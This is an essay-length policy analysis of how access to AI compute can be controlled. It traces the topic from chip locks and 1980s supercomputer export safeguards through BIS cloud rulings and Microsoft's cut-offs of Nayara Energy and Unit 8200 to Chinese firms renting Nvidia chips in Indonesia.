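A capable attacker who holds the chip may also be able to defeat the lock. The cost per chip depends on whether the same method works on other chips. A method that works on every chip of one design is nonrival, and people can share it as they share model weights. If it costs $5 million to develop, that comes to $5,000 a chip for a smuggler with 1,000 chips, but $50 a chip if it is used on 100,000.

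A lock is more secure if an attacker has to break it separately on each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes a secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. It estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but only if the chips' holders cooperate. If each attempt to break in had a one-in-five chance of destroying a $25,000 chip, a smuggler would need an average of 1.25 chips for every one that still worked, which would add $6,250 to its cost. An honest owner would lose $25,000 if a false alarm destroyed a chip.

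## Supercomputers sold abroad with limits on who could use them

A location check can confirm that a chip is in an approved building, but it can't show whose work the chip is doing. The US government had the same problem in the 1980s with supercomputers sold abroad. A machine could stay at its approved site and still run calculations for someone who would never have received a license to buy it.

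So few of these machines existed that watching each one was realistic. A memo in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers that the CIA later released, counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's. Each cost more than $10 million. According to Sanger (1985), in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, they could solve in a day problems that took the largest conventional computers months or years. Weather services wanted them for forecasts, but they could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes.

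The United States and its allies kept supercomputers from the Soviet bloc through Cocom, a committee that coordinated Western export controls. William Schneider, an under secretary of state, saw that these controls would be futile if Soviet-bloc scientists could run their programs on supercomputers in other countries. The United States therefore agreed with Japan, the only other country that made them, that both would sell supercomputers abroad only if the buyer promised to give no access to citizens of the countries on Cocom's list.

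### The Cray at India's weather service

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that such a machine could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines needed more than 150 hours. American officials wanted safeguards on how India used the machine because India bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union and had exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

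Negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without warning, and India had objected that this would infringe on its sovereignty. The terms were secret, but the Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped both demands.

India and the United States signed the agreement in October 1987. India had asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a deal worth $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In November, an Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors and that the XMP-14 had less capacity, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). The weather center,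 NCMRWF, says the machine was dedicated on March 25, 1989.

Official records or reports from the time establish the model, the place and the date, but the evidence for the safeguards on site is weaker. In *Fray over Cray*, an Indian magazine article, Martin and Raghuram (1996) wrote that the computer was under "direct US security till 1994" and that the United States had blocked its use in space and nuclear research. This is hard to reconcile with the Monitor's report. Perhaps Americans guarded the machine while Indians ran it, or perhaps the negotiators restored some American supervision before they signed. In *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, Arquilla (1996) wrote that the manufacturer's American technicians typically ran an exported supercomputer in a separate, secure building and gave the buyer only the results. He was describing such exports in general, so his account doesn't establish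 what happened in New Delhi.

The best-known story about the weather computer is that Indian aeronautical engineers wanted to use it for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and were refused. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) traces the story to a Times of India report from May 1992. The Indian press complained of "American highhandedness". Cray's officials later cited the story as proof that their safeguards worked, while defending the sale of a second machine to India.

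The Indian press and the American manufacturer had opposite reasons for telling this story, which makes it more believable. But Auerbach's article doesn't identify who turned the engineers away, and Cray had a commercial interest in presenting the refusal as a success. If the story is true, the safeguards excluded a particular group from a machine that was already in their country. This was feasible because there was a single computer in one building with one official purpose, so the engineers had to ask someone for permission.

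The second machine, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, was never delivered. American officials argued for two years over how to keep India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then India had built its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers. The Param cost $350,000, against $10 million for a basic Cray, and India could use it for anything, including its nuclear program. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. The gap was probably smaller in practice. An engineer who had helped adapt the center's forecasting program for the Param told Martin and Raghuram that its performance had been unstable, though by then he worked for Cray's side of the business.

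Lisa Kjaer, a Cray executive, blamed the lost sale partly on India's anger at giving up control over how it used the machine. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that opposed such exports, thought the policy had succeeded because it had forced India to build its own computer instead of buying a better one. The conditions delayed India and cost it money, but they also gave it a reason to stop depending on a supplier that imposed them.

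### Guards, cameras and program checks

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on stricter safeguards for supercomputers exported to countries that worried them. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists constant monitoring by security staff, inspections of programs, audits of computer activity, and limits on who could use the machine and for what kinds of programs. At the time, any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second counted as a supercomputer.

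The Hong Kong Observatory accepted similar terms for its own Cray. Tech Monitor reported that cameras monitored the machine around the clock and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. The rules barred even Chan Chik-cheung, the observatory's senior scientific officer for weather forecasting.

These safeguards depended on people on site. Guards could recognize users, and technicians could look at a program before running it. Paying a few staff added little to the cost of a machine priced at $10 million or more. The method was much less suited to a computer with hundreds of users in different places.

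### Soviet-bloc scientists at American universities

In 1985 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was planning to spend $200 million on supercomputer centers at four universities, which would serve thousands of researchers. Its draft contracts barred the centers from letting scientists from Warsaw Pact countries or China use the supercomputers. Three of the universities, Princeton, Cornell and Illinois, refused the clause.

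The Pentagon worried more about foreigners using supercomputers than about theft. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) reports that officials said Soviet visitors could use the machines to work on aerodynamics, nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Stephen Bryen, who directed the Pentagon's work on technology exports, said it made no sense to give foreigners access in America to machines that the government wouldn't export to their home countries. His argument is hard to fault if what matters is the computing rather than the machine.

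The US government also had an awkward diplomatic problem, because Japan had turned down three dozen visa applications to keep people from restricted countries away from its supercomputers, while the United States had no equivalent rule. Schneider acknowledged in the memo that scientists from those countries had already received hundreds of hours on American machines, and that some people thought this was more than enough for significant military work.

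The universities objected mainly on principle. The centers did no classified work, and administrators didn't want to police foreign students and colleagues whom the government had admitted to the country. The American Physical Society called the restriction an "unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom", according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*.

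Academics also doubted the danger. Computer time was scarce, and they told Sanger that a Soviet scientist was unlikely to reveal a secret military project by running it on an American computer. John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputer program, checked the names of 700 lead researchers and found two who might be excluded, both Czech. That is about 0.3 percent, though the count leaves out the students and visitors who worked under them.

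Remote users made the Pentagon's plan much harder to carry out. Researchers could reach supercomputers through several networks, including Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. A government working group proposed physical security for every remote terminal, the screen and keyboard a person used to reach the machine. When officials met on August 12, 1985, NSF said this was impracticable because there were too many terminals. It suggested better security on the front-end computers, which received users' jobs and passed them to the supercomputer. The group sent the question back for more thought.

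NSF's suggestion would have moved access control from the user's desk to the computer's login. An operator can check an account and password at login but can't see who is typing. Cloud providers now control access in much the same way.

Companies that rented out computer time left another gap in the limits. A scientist barred from Cornell's computer could perhaps have bought hours from Boeing instead. In the memo, Schneider counted two private supercomputers whose owners leased time to any customer, and noted that such centers knew their customers less well than universities did. In Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, Arthur Kusinski of NSF called commercial time "a loophole that will need to be sewn tight".

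On September 27, NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed monitoring as an alternative to a ban. The centers would record each person's use to the millisecond, and NSF would make the list of users available to intelligence agencies. Peer reviewers would approve most projects before they received any computing time. Bloch thought break-ins were a smaller risk than misuse by authorized users, and he expected colleagues to notice anyone who used more time than their research needed.

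His plan would probably have caught a researcher who used 50 hours on a project that needed five, but it would have been less likely to catch one who spent an approved five hours on a different problem, because a usage log doesn't show what a calculation is for. Still, Schneider argued in his memo that Soviet-bloc scientists were unlikely to attempt military work if they thought someone was monitoring them, so even imperfect records could have deterred them.

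NSF dropped the ban from its contracts. In December 1985 the government was still debating a national policy.

### Naming remote users in advance

The United States developed a more formal system for exports. Sellers needed a license to send powerful computers to certain countries, and buyers often had to sign a security safeguard plan, which set out how they would protect the machine. The United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1995 it sorted countries into groups. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and much of the Middle East were in Tier 3, which could buy powerful machines only under conditions.

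BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the early 2000s, told sellers to always state in their license applications whether anyone would use the computer remotely, where those users were, and whether they would have full or limited access. Someone with full access could run any program, while someone with limited access might only be able to use accounting software.

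If remote users had full access, BIS could require an addendum to the safeguard plan for each of their sites, usually signed by someone responsible there. A large company whose branches ran only business software needed just one plan. If a Russian university wanted to share a computer with three institutes, each free to run its own programs, BIS could ask for the university's plan and three addenda. It would most likely also want the Russian government to certify the plan.

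This system rightly required information about who would use the computer, not only who would own it. But the information came from the buyer, and BIS received it before anyone had used the machine. Getting a signature from each site was manageable with three institutes but would have been unworkable with 3,000 customers who changed from week to week.

Even a short list of permitted users could include some who worried officials. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a Cray supercomputer for a network of Israeli universities. In 1989 the United States had refused a license for a Cray at one of them, the Technion, because the university did research on nuclear-capable missiles. The new network also included the Weizmann Institute, whose scientists had studied physics relevant to bomb design. Cray and American officials said a security plan would minimize the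 risk.

The system also covered fewer machines as computers improved and officials raised the thresholds. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* gives an example from the mid-1990s. A government committee had voted against a sale to a secret Israeli site that Americans couldn't enter. Then a policy change ended the security plan requirement for machines below 7,000 MTOPS, and the sale could go ahead even though Americans still couldn't enter the site.

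License applications for all destinations fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Sellers who needed no license didn't have to name the remote users in an application.

### What inspectors could see

The government remained responsible for checking computers after delivery. GAO found in 1998 that these checks were generally "of reduced value" because of how officials carried them out. The government also received incomplete reports on computer exports, so it didn't have a full list of machines to check.

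Better inspections would have solved only part of the problem. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) pointed out that a visit could verify where a computer was but not how its owner used it. A computer looks the same to an inspector whether it was last used to model the weather or a warhead. To find out, the inspector needs records of past jobs, which the owner controls.

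American officials could seldom visit the computers sold to China. The Chinese government resisted visits until June 1998, when it agreed to let the United States request access to some computers, with substantial limits. The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, counting planned deliveries for much of 1998. About 580 of them had needed no license.

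Single large machines were becoming less important. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) noted in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that most new desktop computers in 2004 could do 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. Users could also link ordinary computers into clusters. Grids made distant machines work as one system, so a safeguard plan for one room covered only a small part of it.

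### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the export rules applied to grid and cloud computing. It explained that its customers ran programs on a shared pool of computers and that the provider couldn't see what those programs did. BIS (2009) replied on January 13 with an advisory opinion, a letter that interprets the rules for a particular set of facts.

BIS decided that providing computing capacity is a service and not an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. If the provider also sent controlled software or non-public technical instructions, sending those would still be an export. If a foreign customer took the results of a calculation out of the country, the provider would not normally count as the exporter.

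In 1985 the Pentagon wanted to exclude people from American supercomputers because of their nationality. Under the 2009 opinion, companies could rent out far more computing power without having to ask about their customers' nationality.

BIS still required an American provider to get a license if it knew that its service would directly help with missiles in certain listed countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability that its service would help in these ways, so a provider couldn't ignore obvious signs. But a provider that never saw its customers' programs would rarely have that awareness. BIS also warned that Treasury Department sanctions might require a separate license for some customers.

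The company also asked about computers that were already abroad. License Exception APP let sellers export certain computers without applying for a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or remotely. Cloud providers had pooled some of these computers with other machines. The company said that its software assigned customers to whatever capacity was free, so nobody could tell whether a given customer had used a restricted computer.

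BIS agreed that the access limits did not apply in such a case. It said it had meant them for individual systems on which someone could identify each user's access. If the provider could tell who was using a particular computer, the limits still applied, even if the provider used that computer to offer a service.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 computers, 10 of which came with access limits. A job that runs on one computer, chosen at random, has a 1 percent chance of using a restricted one. If the job runs on 100 computers, the chance that it uses at least one restricted computer is about 65 percent. The provider could exclude barred nationals from the whole pool, but they would then also lose access to the 990 unrestricted computers. BIS considered this impractical and dropped the limits on the restricted computers instead.

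BIS could have asked for better records. Scheduling software has to send every job to some machine, so a provider could presumably build it to log the choice, or to keep certain customers off certain computers. BIS relied on the company's statement that this was impossible. BIS's answer also gave providers an incentive not to develop ways to trace their users, because those that couldn't trace them had fewer obligations.

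The older access limits relied on a link between a user and a particular machine. The guard at the weather center had one computer to protect, and a safeguard plan named the sites that could use it. Pooling removed that link because a customer might use dozens of computers in an afternoon without choosing any of them, and another customer might use the same ones minutes later. The hardware was still rival, but the provider could no longer use a rule attached to one computer to determine whom to exclude.

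BIS built on the opinion twice. In 2011 it advised that a provider did not need an export license merely because its foreign network administrators could see customers' controlled data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that no software was exported when customers used it on a provider's server without downloading it, because they sent in data and got processed data back. Even a foreign government could use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a license, although it might have needed one to receive a copy.

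In 2026 BIS tightened its rules on remote access, though only for some AI chips. Providers could turn customers away before then, because they managed the accounts, passwords and billing. They could close an account without knowing which computers it had used. But the export rules seldom required them to find out who was behind an account.

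## Cloud providers that cut off a customer

A cloud provider can shut out a customer by blocking the customer's login, stopping its programs and renting the same chips to someone else. The provider doesn't have to find the chips, seize them or put a lock inside them.

In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to two large customers, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit. These cases are good evidence of how a provider decides to exclude a customer. They are weaker evidence of what a company loses when it can no longer use rented AI chips, because both involved storage and software as well as computing.

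### Nayara Energy, July 2025

On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a stake. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and tools even though it had paid for its licenses in full. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara's employees could no longer use Outlook email or Teams, and that the company turned to the Indian internet firm Rediff for temporary help.

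The outage was short. Rediff (2025), the stand-in supplier's news site, dates the suspension to a Monday, apparently July 28. But the Delhi High Court issued notice of Nayara's lawsuit that same day, which would be remarkably quick, so the suspension may have begun earlier. Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, July 30, before the hearing. Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to act. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

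Nayara, which owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, had to cut back operations at its refinery that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cutback to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. Losing Microsoft's services seems mainly to have disrupted office work.

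Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to Nayara, an Indian customer. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified this and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. In The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that services had been restored and said that talks with the EU were continuing. Either the sanctions allowed more than Microsoft first thought, or it reconsidered because of a lawsuit in a large market.

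### The Israeli military's Unit 8200, September 2025

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which republishes a later Guardian article, says the recordings took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. The project began after Microsoft's chief executive met the unit's commander in 2021.

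Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, and said its standard terms prohibited such use. On September 25, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft reached this decision without opening the customer's files. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence there that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

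Microsoft could therefore see that the customer was using a lot of storage, but needed outsiders to tell it what the storage was for. It announced the cut-off 50 days after the Guardian's report, while employees and investors were pressing it to act. Without journalists and their sources, it might not have acted at all.

The cut-off was also narrow. Smith said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A campaign spokesperson quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services" to one unit and left most of its contract with the Israeli military intact.

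By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved its recordings. Sources told the Guardian that the transfer out of the Netherlands took place in early August, within days of the first report. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, 8,000 terabytes takes

8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds,

or about a week. Even a 15-gigabit link could have moved everything in the 50 days before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft could take back its storage space and AI services, but the customer kept the information.

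Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites the case as evidence that private companies, as well as governments, may use "kill switches". The kill switch in this case required no new hardware, unlike the chip locks that Nvidia rejected.

### Selling and renting compared

The table compares someone who sells chips with someone who rents them out.

| | Selling chips | Renting chips out |
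|---|---|---|
| When exclusion is possible | Before delivery | Before and throughout the rental |
| How fast it works | At once before delivery; afterwards someone must find and seize the chip | Almost at once after the provider decides |
| Whether it can be partial | The seller can limit the number and type of chips | The provider can also limit hours, services or individual accounts |
| Whether it can be reversed | A refused sale can go ahead later; a completed one is hard to undo | The provider can cut off access and restore it |
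| What information it needs | The buyer and destination before delivery; the chip's location afterwards | Which account to close, and a reason for closing it |

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones. Buyers can combine many small purchases into one large cluster, whereas renters have computing power only while using it, and the provider knows how much they are using.

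The argument is right about what providers can do, but exclusion is often harder than it implies. A provider can stop a program in seconds but may need weeks to decide whether it should, and it can't take back the chip-hours it supplies in the meantime. It has more information than a chip seller, but it has to keep checking whether its earlier decision is still right, while the seller decides only once.

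Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days to train a model, and the provider closes its account after ten days. The developer has used 240,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours it needs. Developers regularly save the unfinished model's weights and the other data they need to resume training. If the developer has a copy elsewhere, it can continue on another provider's chips after a short delay and needs only the remaining 480,000 chip-hours. If its only copy is in the closed account, it loses the ten days of work and must start again.

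Cutting off a customer that runs a finished model has a more immediate effect. The service stops for all of that customer's users, who may have done nothing wrong. The customer can resume service once it has copied the model's weights to another provider's chips, if enough are free.

A provider can take smaller steps than cutting off a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it could stop one suspicious job, reduce the number of chips the customer can use, or slow the customer's access until a regulator gives approval. The paper compares the last measure to a bank holding a payment for review. These measures do less harm if the suspicion is mistaken, but the provider still needs some grounds for it.

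### What a provider can see

A provider bills customers for chips and hours, so it has records of both. It usually also knows a customer's name, address, card or bank details, and the internet addresses and devices used to log in. Customers can fake many of these personal details, but Heim and colleagues rate the records of chips and hours as very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, since they come from the provider's own systems.

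Those records are enough to put an upper limit on what a customer could have done. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A customer that rents 10,000 of them for 30 days can therefore do no more than

10,000 × 30 × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25

operations of that kind. This is about a quarter of 10^26, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The provider can rule out such a large training run on these chips without knowing anything about the programs.

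A cloud provider can learn more from power consumption and network traffic. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in regular patterns. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected such data to improve their services. In earlier research, software trained on measurements from more than 3,000 GPU jobs identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running.

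That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and none of them was trying to disguise a job. Even a small error rate also produces many false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It will flag 19 of the training runs and 499 other jobs, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms will be correct. The provider can avoid most of the false alarms by first excluding jobs that use too few chips to be large training runs, because few customers rent tens of thousands of chips.

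Providers have a much harder time seeing the content of a customer's work. They generally don't inspect customers' code or data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to keep the system running. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, can make inspection technically impossible. The chip runs the job in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read, and the customer decides what to reveal.

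Confidential computing makes selective exclusion harder, though the provider can still close an account. If the provider can't tell which of a customer's jobs is running a dangerous model, it has to stop all of them or none. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and cutting off a particular model as currently impossible without looking at code or data.

They also suggest that the same hardware could let a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. For example, a developer might show that it had run a required safety test, without handing over the model. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this in everyday use. A customer with something to hide would presumably decline, so a provider would have to make the proof a condition of renting.

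### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have long had to find out who their customers are, who owns them and where their money comes from. Egan and Heim proposed similar know-your-customer checks for people who rent very large amounts of computing power. The checks would start at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, a level only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and governments would adjust the threshold over time.

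A provider would collect proof that the customer's company exists, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would ask what the computing is for and whether the customer plans to sublet any of it. It would then watch for changes in use, such as when a customer that said it would run a model seems to be training one. It would report high-risk customers to the government, including those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

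Banking also shows how such rules can fail. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, banks reported much more. Customers then became more evasive, splitting large sums into smaller ones because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day.

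A developer could split a training run in the same way. Suppose the reporting level is 10^26 operations and the developer does a quarter of the work with each of four providers, copying the partly trained weights from one to the next. At a realistic speed, each quarter takes 20,000 H100s about 36 days. No provider sees a total above the reporting level. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of use as well, since a customer using 20,000 chips is noticeable on the first day. Providers could also share information about their customers, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

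Heim and colleagues propose that providers check American customers too, because dangerous models could come from domestic developers. Under their proposal, a provider could refuse to supply computing power for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, but not of American customers. BIS said the rule would also let the government restrict access for foreigners who used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would have had to report foreign customers whose training runs could produce a large model useful for such activity. Critics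 argued that checking every foreign customer would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But since November 2026, it has expected AI chip exporters to keep records of the customer checks at foreign data centers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

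### How excluded customers get back in

A barred customer can open an account under another name. Checking a passport or a company register catches crude forgeries but may miss a real company acting for someone else. Hao Global, through which Alan Hsu bought smuggled H100s, had existed since 2014 and would probably have passed a check of its incorporation papers. A provider would have had a better chance of catching it by asking why an inactive firm could suddenly spend millions and where the money came from.

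Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may need to commission intelligence reports on some customers, as banks do for risky clients. A provider can afford this for a customer that wants to spend $50 million on training, but it makes no sense for one that rents eight chips for an afternoon.

Resellers create another gap. A company might rent 5,000 chips from a large provider and sublet them to 200 customers. The large provider knows who the reseller is but may not know who the 200 customers are. If it learns that one of them is barred, it can ask the reseller to cut that customer off. If the reseller refuses, the provider can be sure of excluding that customer only by cutting off all 200. An honest reseller makes exclusion easier because it knows its customers better than the large provider does, but a careless one can let barred customers in despite the large provider's checks.

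Identity checks do little to stop the use of stolen accounts, because the name on the account is genuine. The provider has to notice a change in behavior, such as a login from a new country or a sudden jump in the number of chips. If a thief uses a stolen password to rent 500 chips and nobody notices for 48 hours, the thief gets 24,000 chip-hours and runs up a $48,000 bill at $2 an hour. Closing the account stops the theft but also locks out its rightful owner. Limits on how many chips an account can suddenly add would reduce the loss but also slow down honest customers with urgent work.

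A customer can also move to a competing provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. This is harder for customers that need more computing. Many providers can supply eight chips, but far fewer can supply 20,000 in one place, joined by a fast network, and other customers may have reserved every cluster of that size. Rivalry therefore helps exclusion, because a second provider can take in a large new customer only if it has free capacity.

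Small customers are therefore the hardest to exclude, as they are when chips are smuggled. Large customers could still look for a provider in a country with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues think any system of checks needs international agreement.

### Depending on someone else's chips

Regulators like rented chips because the provider can cut off access, but this also makes renting risky for customers. S&P Global quotes Nayara's warning that Microsoft had set "a dangerous precedent for corporate overreach" with implications for India's energy supply. As a party to the dispute, Nayara had reason to exaggerate, but it did depend on Microsoft. It had to go to court to get its email back, whereas a company that owns its computers can keep using them during a court case against the supplier.

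Customers can protect their information fairly cheaply by keeping copies elsewhere, but they can't copy chip-hours. To be sure of having computing power after a cut-off, a customer has to pay a second provider to hold chips in reserve or buy its own chips, and either way some of that capacity will sit idle.

The cost of independence from cloud providers depends on how steadily a customer uses its chips. A laboratory that needs 1,000 chips for one month a year can rent 720,000 chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $1.44 million. Buying the chips at $25,000 each would cost $25 million, about the same as 17 years of renting. A company that uses 1,000 chips all year would pay about $17.5 million a year in rent, so buying would pay for itself in less than a year and a half, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. A government that wants secure access for many occasional users could buy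 one cluster for them to share, as long as they don't all need it at once.

Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments were already investing in domestic computing capacity, and listed concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through chips. A cut-off like Nayara's gives governments another reason to invest. India responded to American conditions on supercomputers by building the Param, and Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services partly because it would push China to develop its own capacity. If enough customers leave, American providers will have fewer customers to cut off and will see less of what the rest of the world is doing.

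A data center inside the country does not guarantee access if a foreign company controls the accounts. Nayara's lawsuit named Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which had suspended the Indian company after an EU decision. An Indian provider with its own staff and machines would be harder for the EU to influence, but it would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia. The American government could then refuse the export license for its next order.

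## Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country without breaking American export rules. The chips stayed abroad, and only data crossed the Chinese border. BIS regarded computing power as a service, so its rules covered the sale of chips to a host but seldom restricted who could rent them from the host.

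The early deals were small. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing H100s. In June 2024 his company put more than 300 of the servers into a data center in Brisbane, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them, according to NDTV. In January 2025 a Malaysian investor, Adam Ooi, put $5 million into a similar fund, which lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before it bought hundreds of servers. He said the fund's managers had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up" (Huang and Lin, 2025, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*).

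### INF Tech's racks in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the investigation.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, so Indosat got 2,304 chips for roughly $43,000 each, including the other hardware in the racks. Indosat installed them in Jakarta by October 2025 and rented them to INF Tech.

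Indosat had planned to rent out GPUs since at least early 2024, when it signed up as an Nvidia cloud partner, according to TelecomTV's *Indosat taps Nvidia for AI muscle*. But it didn't buy these racks until it had a customer. The Journal's sources said Aivres found that customer, INF Tech. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, heads the AI institute, reportedly joined the negotiations, though only INF Tech signed the contract.

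| Party | What it had | Whom it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The chips, until it sold them | Aivres before delivery; later, Indosat from repairs and new orders |
| Aivres | The racks, until it sold them | Indosat before delivery |
| Indosat | The racks in Jakarta | INF Tech at any time |
| INF Tech | A rental contract, its data and its models | Nobody from the chips; anyone from its own models |
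| US government | Authority over exports | Indosat before delivery, if it had required a license for Indonesia |
| Indonesian government | Authority over Indosat | INF Tech, by giving Indosat an order |

When Hsu bought H100s for smugglers, he gave Lenovo a false end user. In this case, if the Journal's sources are right, the seller knew the real end user before the sale and could have told an official who asked. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that the Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customer as well as the exporter, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Without the rule, she said, the government was leaving those checks to the companies.

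Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with the export controls, and Indosat's chief executive said Chinese and American customers face the same regulations. Export lawyers told The Wall Street Journal that the deal was legal. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, but the restrictions on Inspur didn't extend to Aivres.

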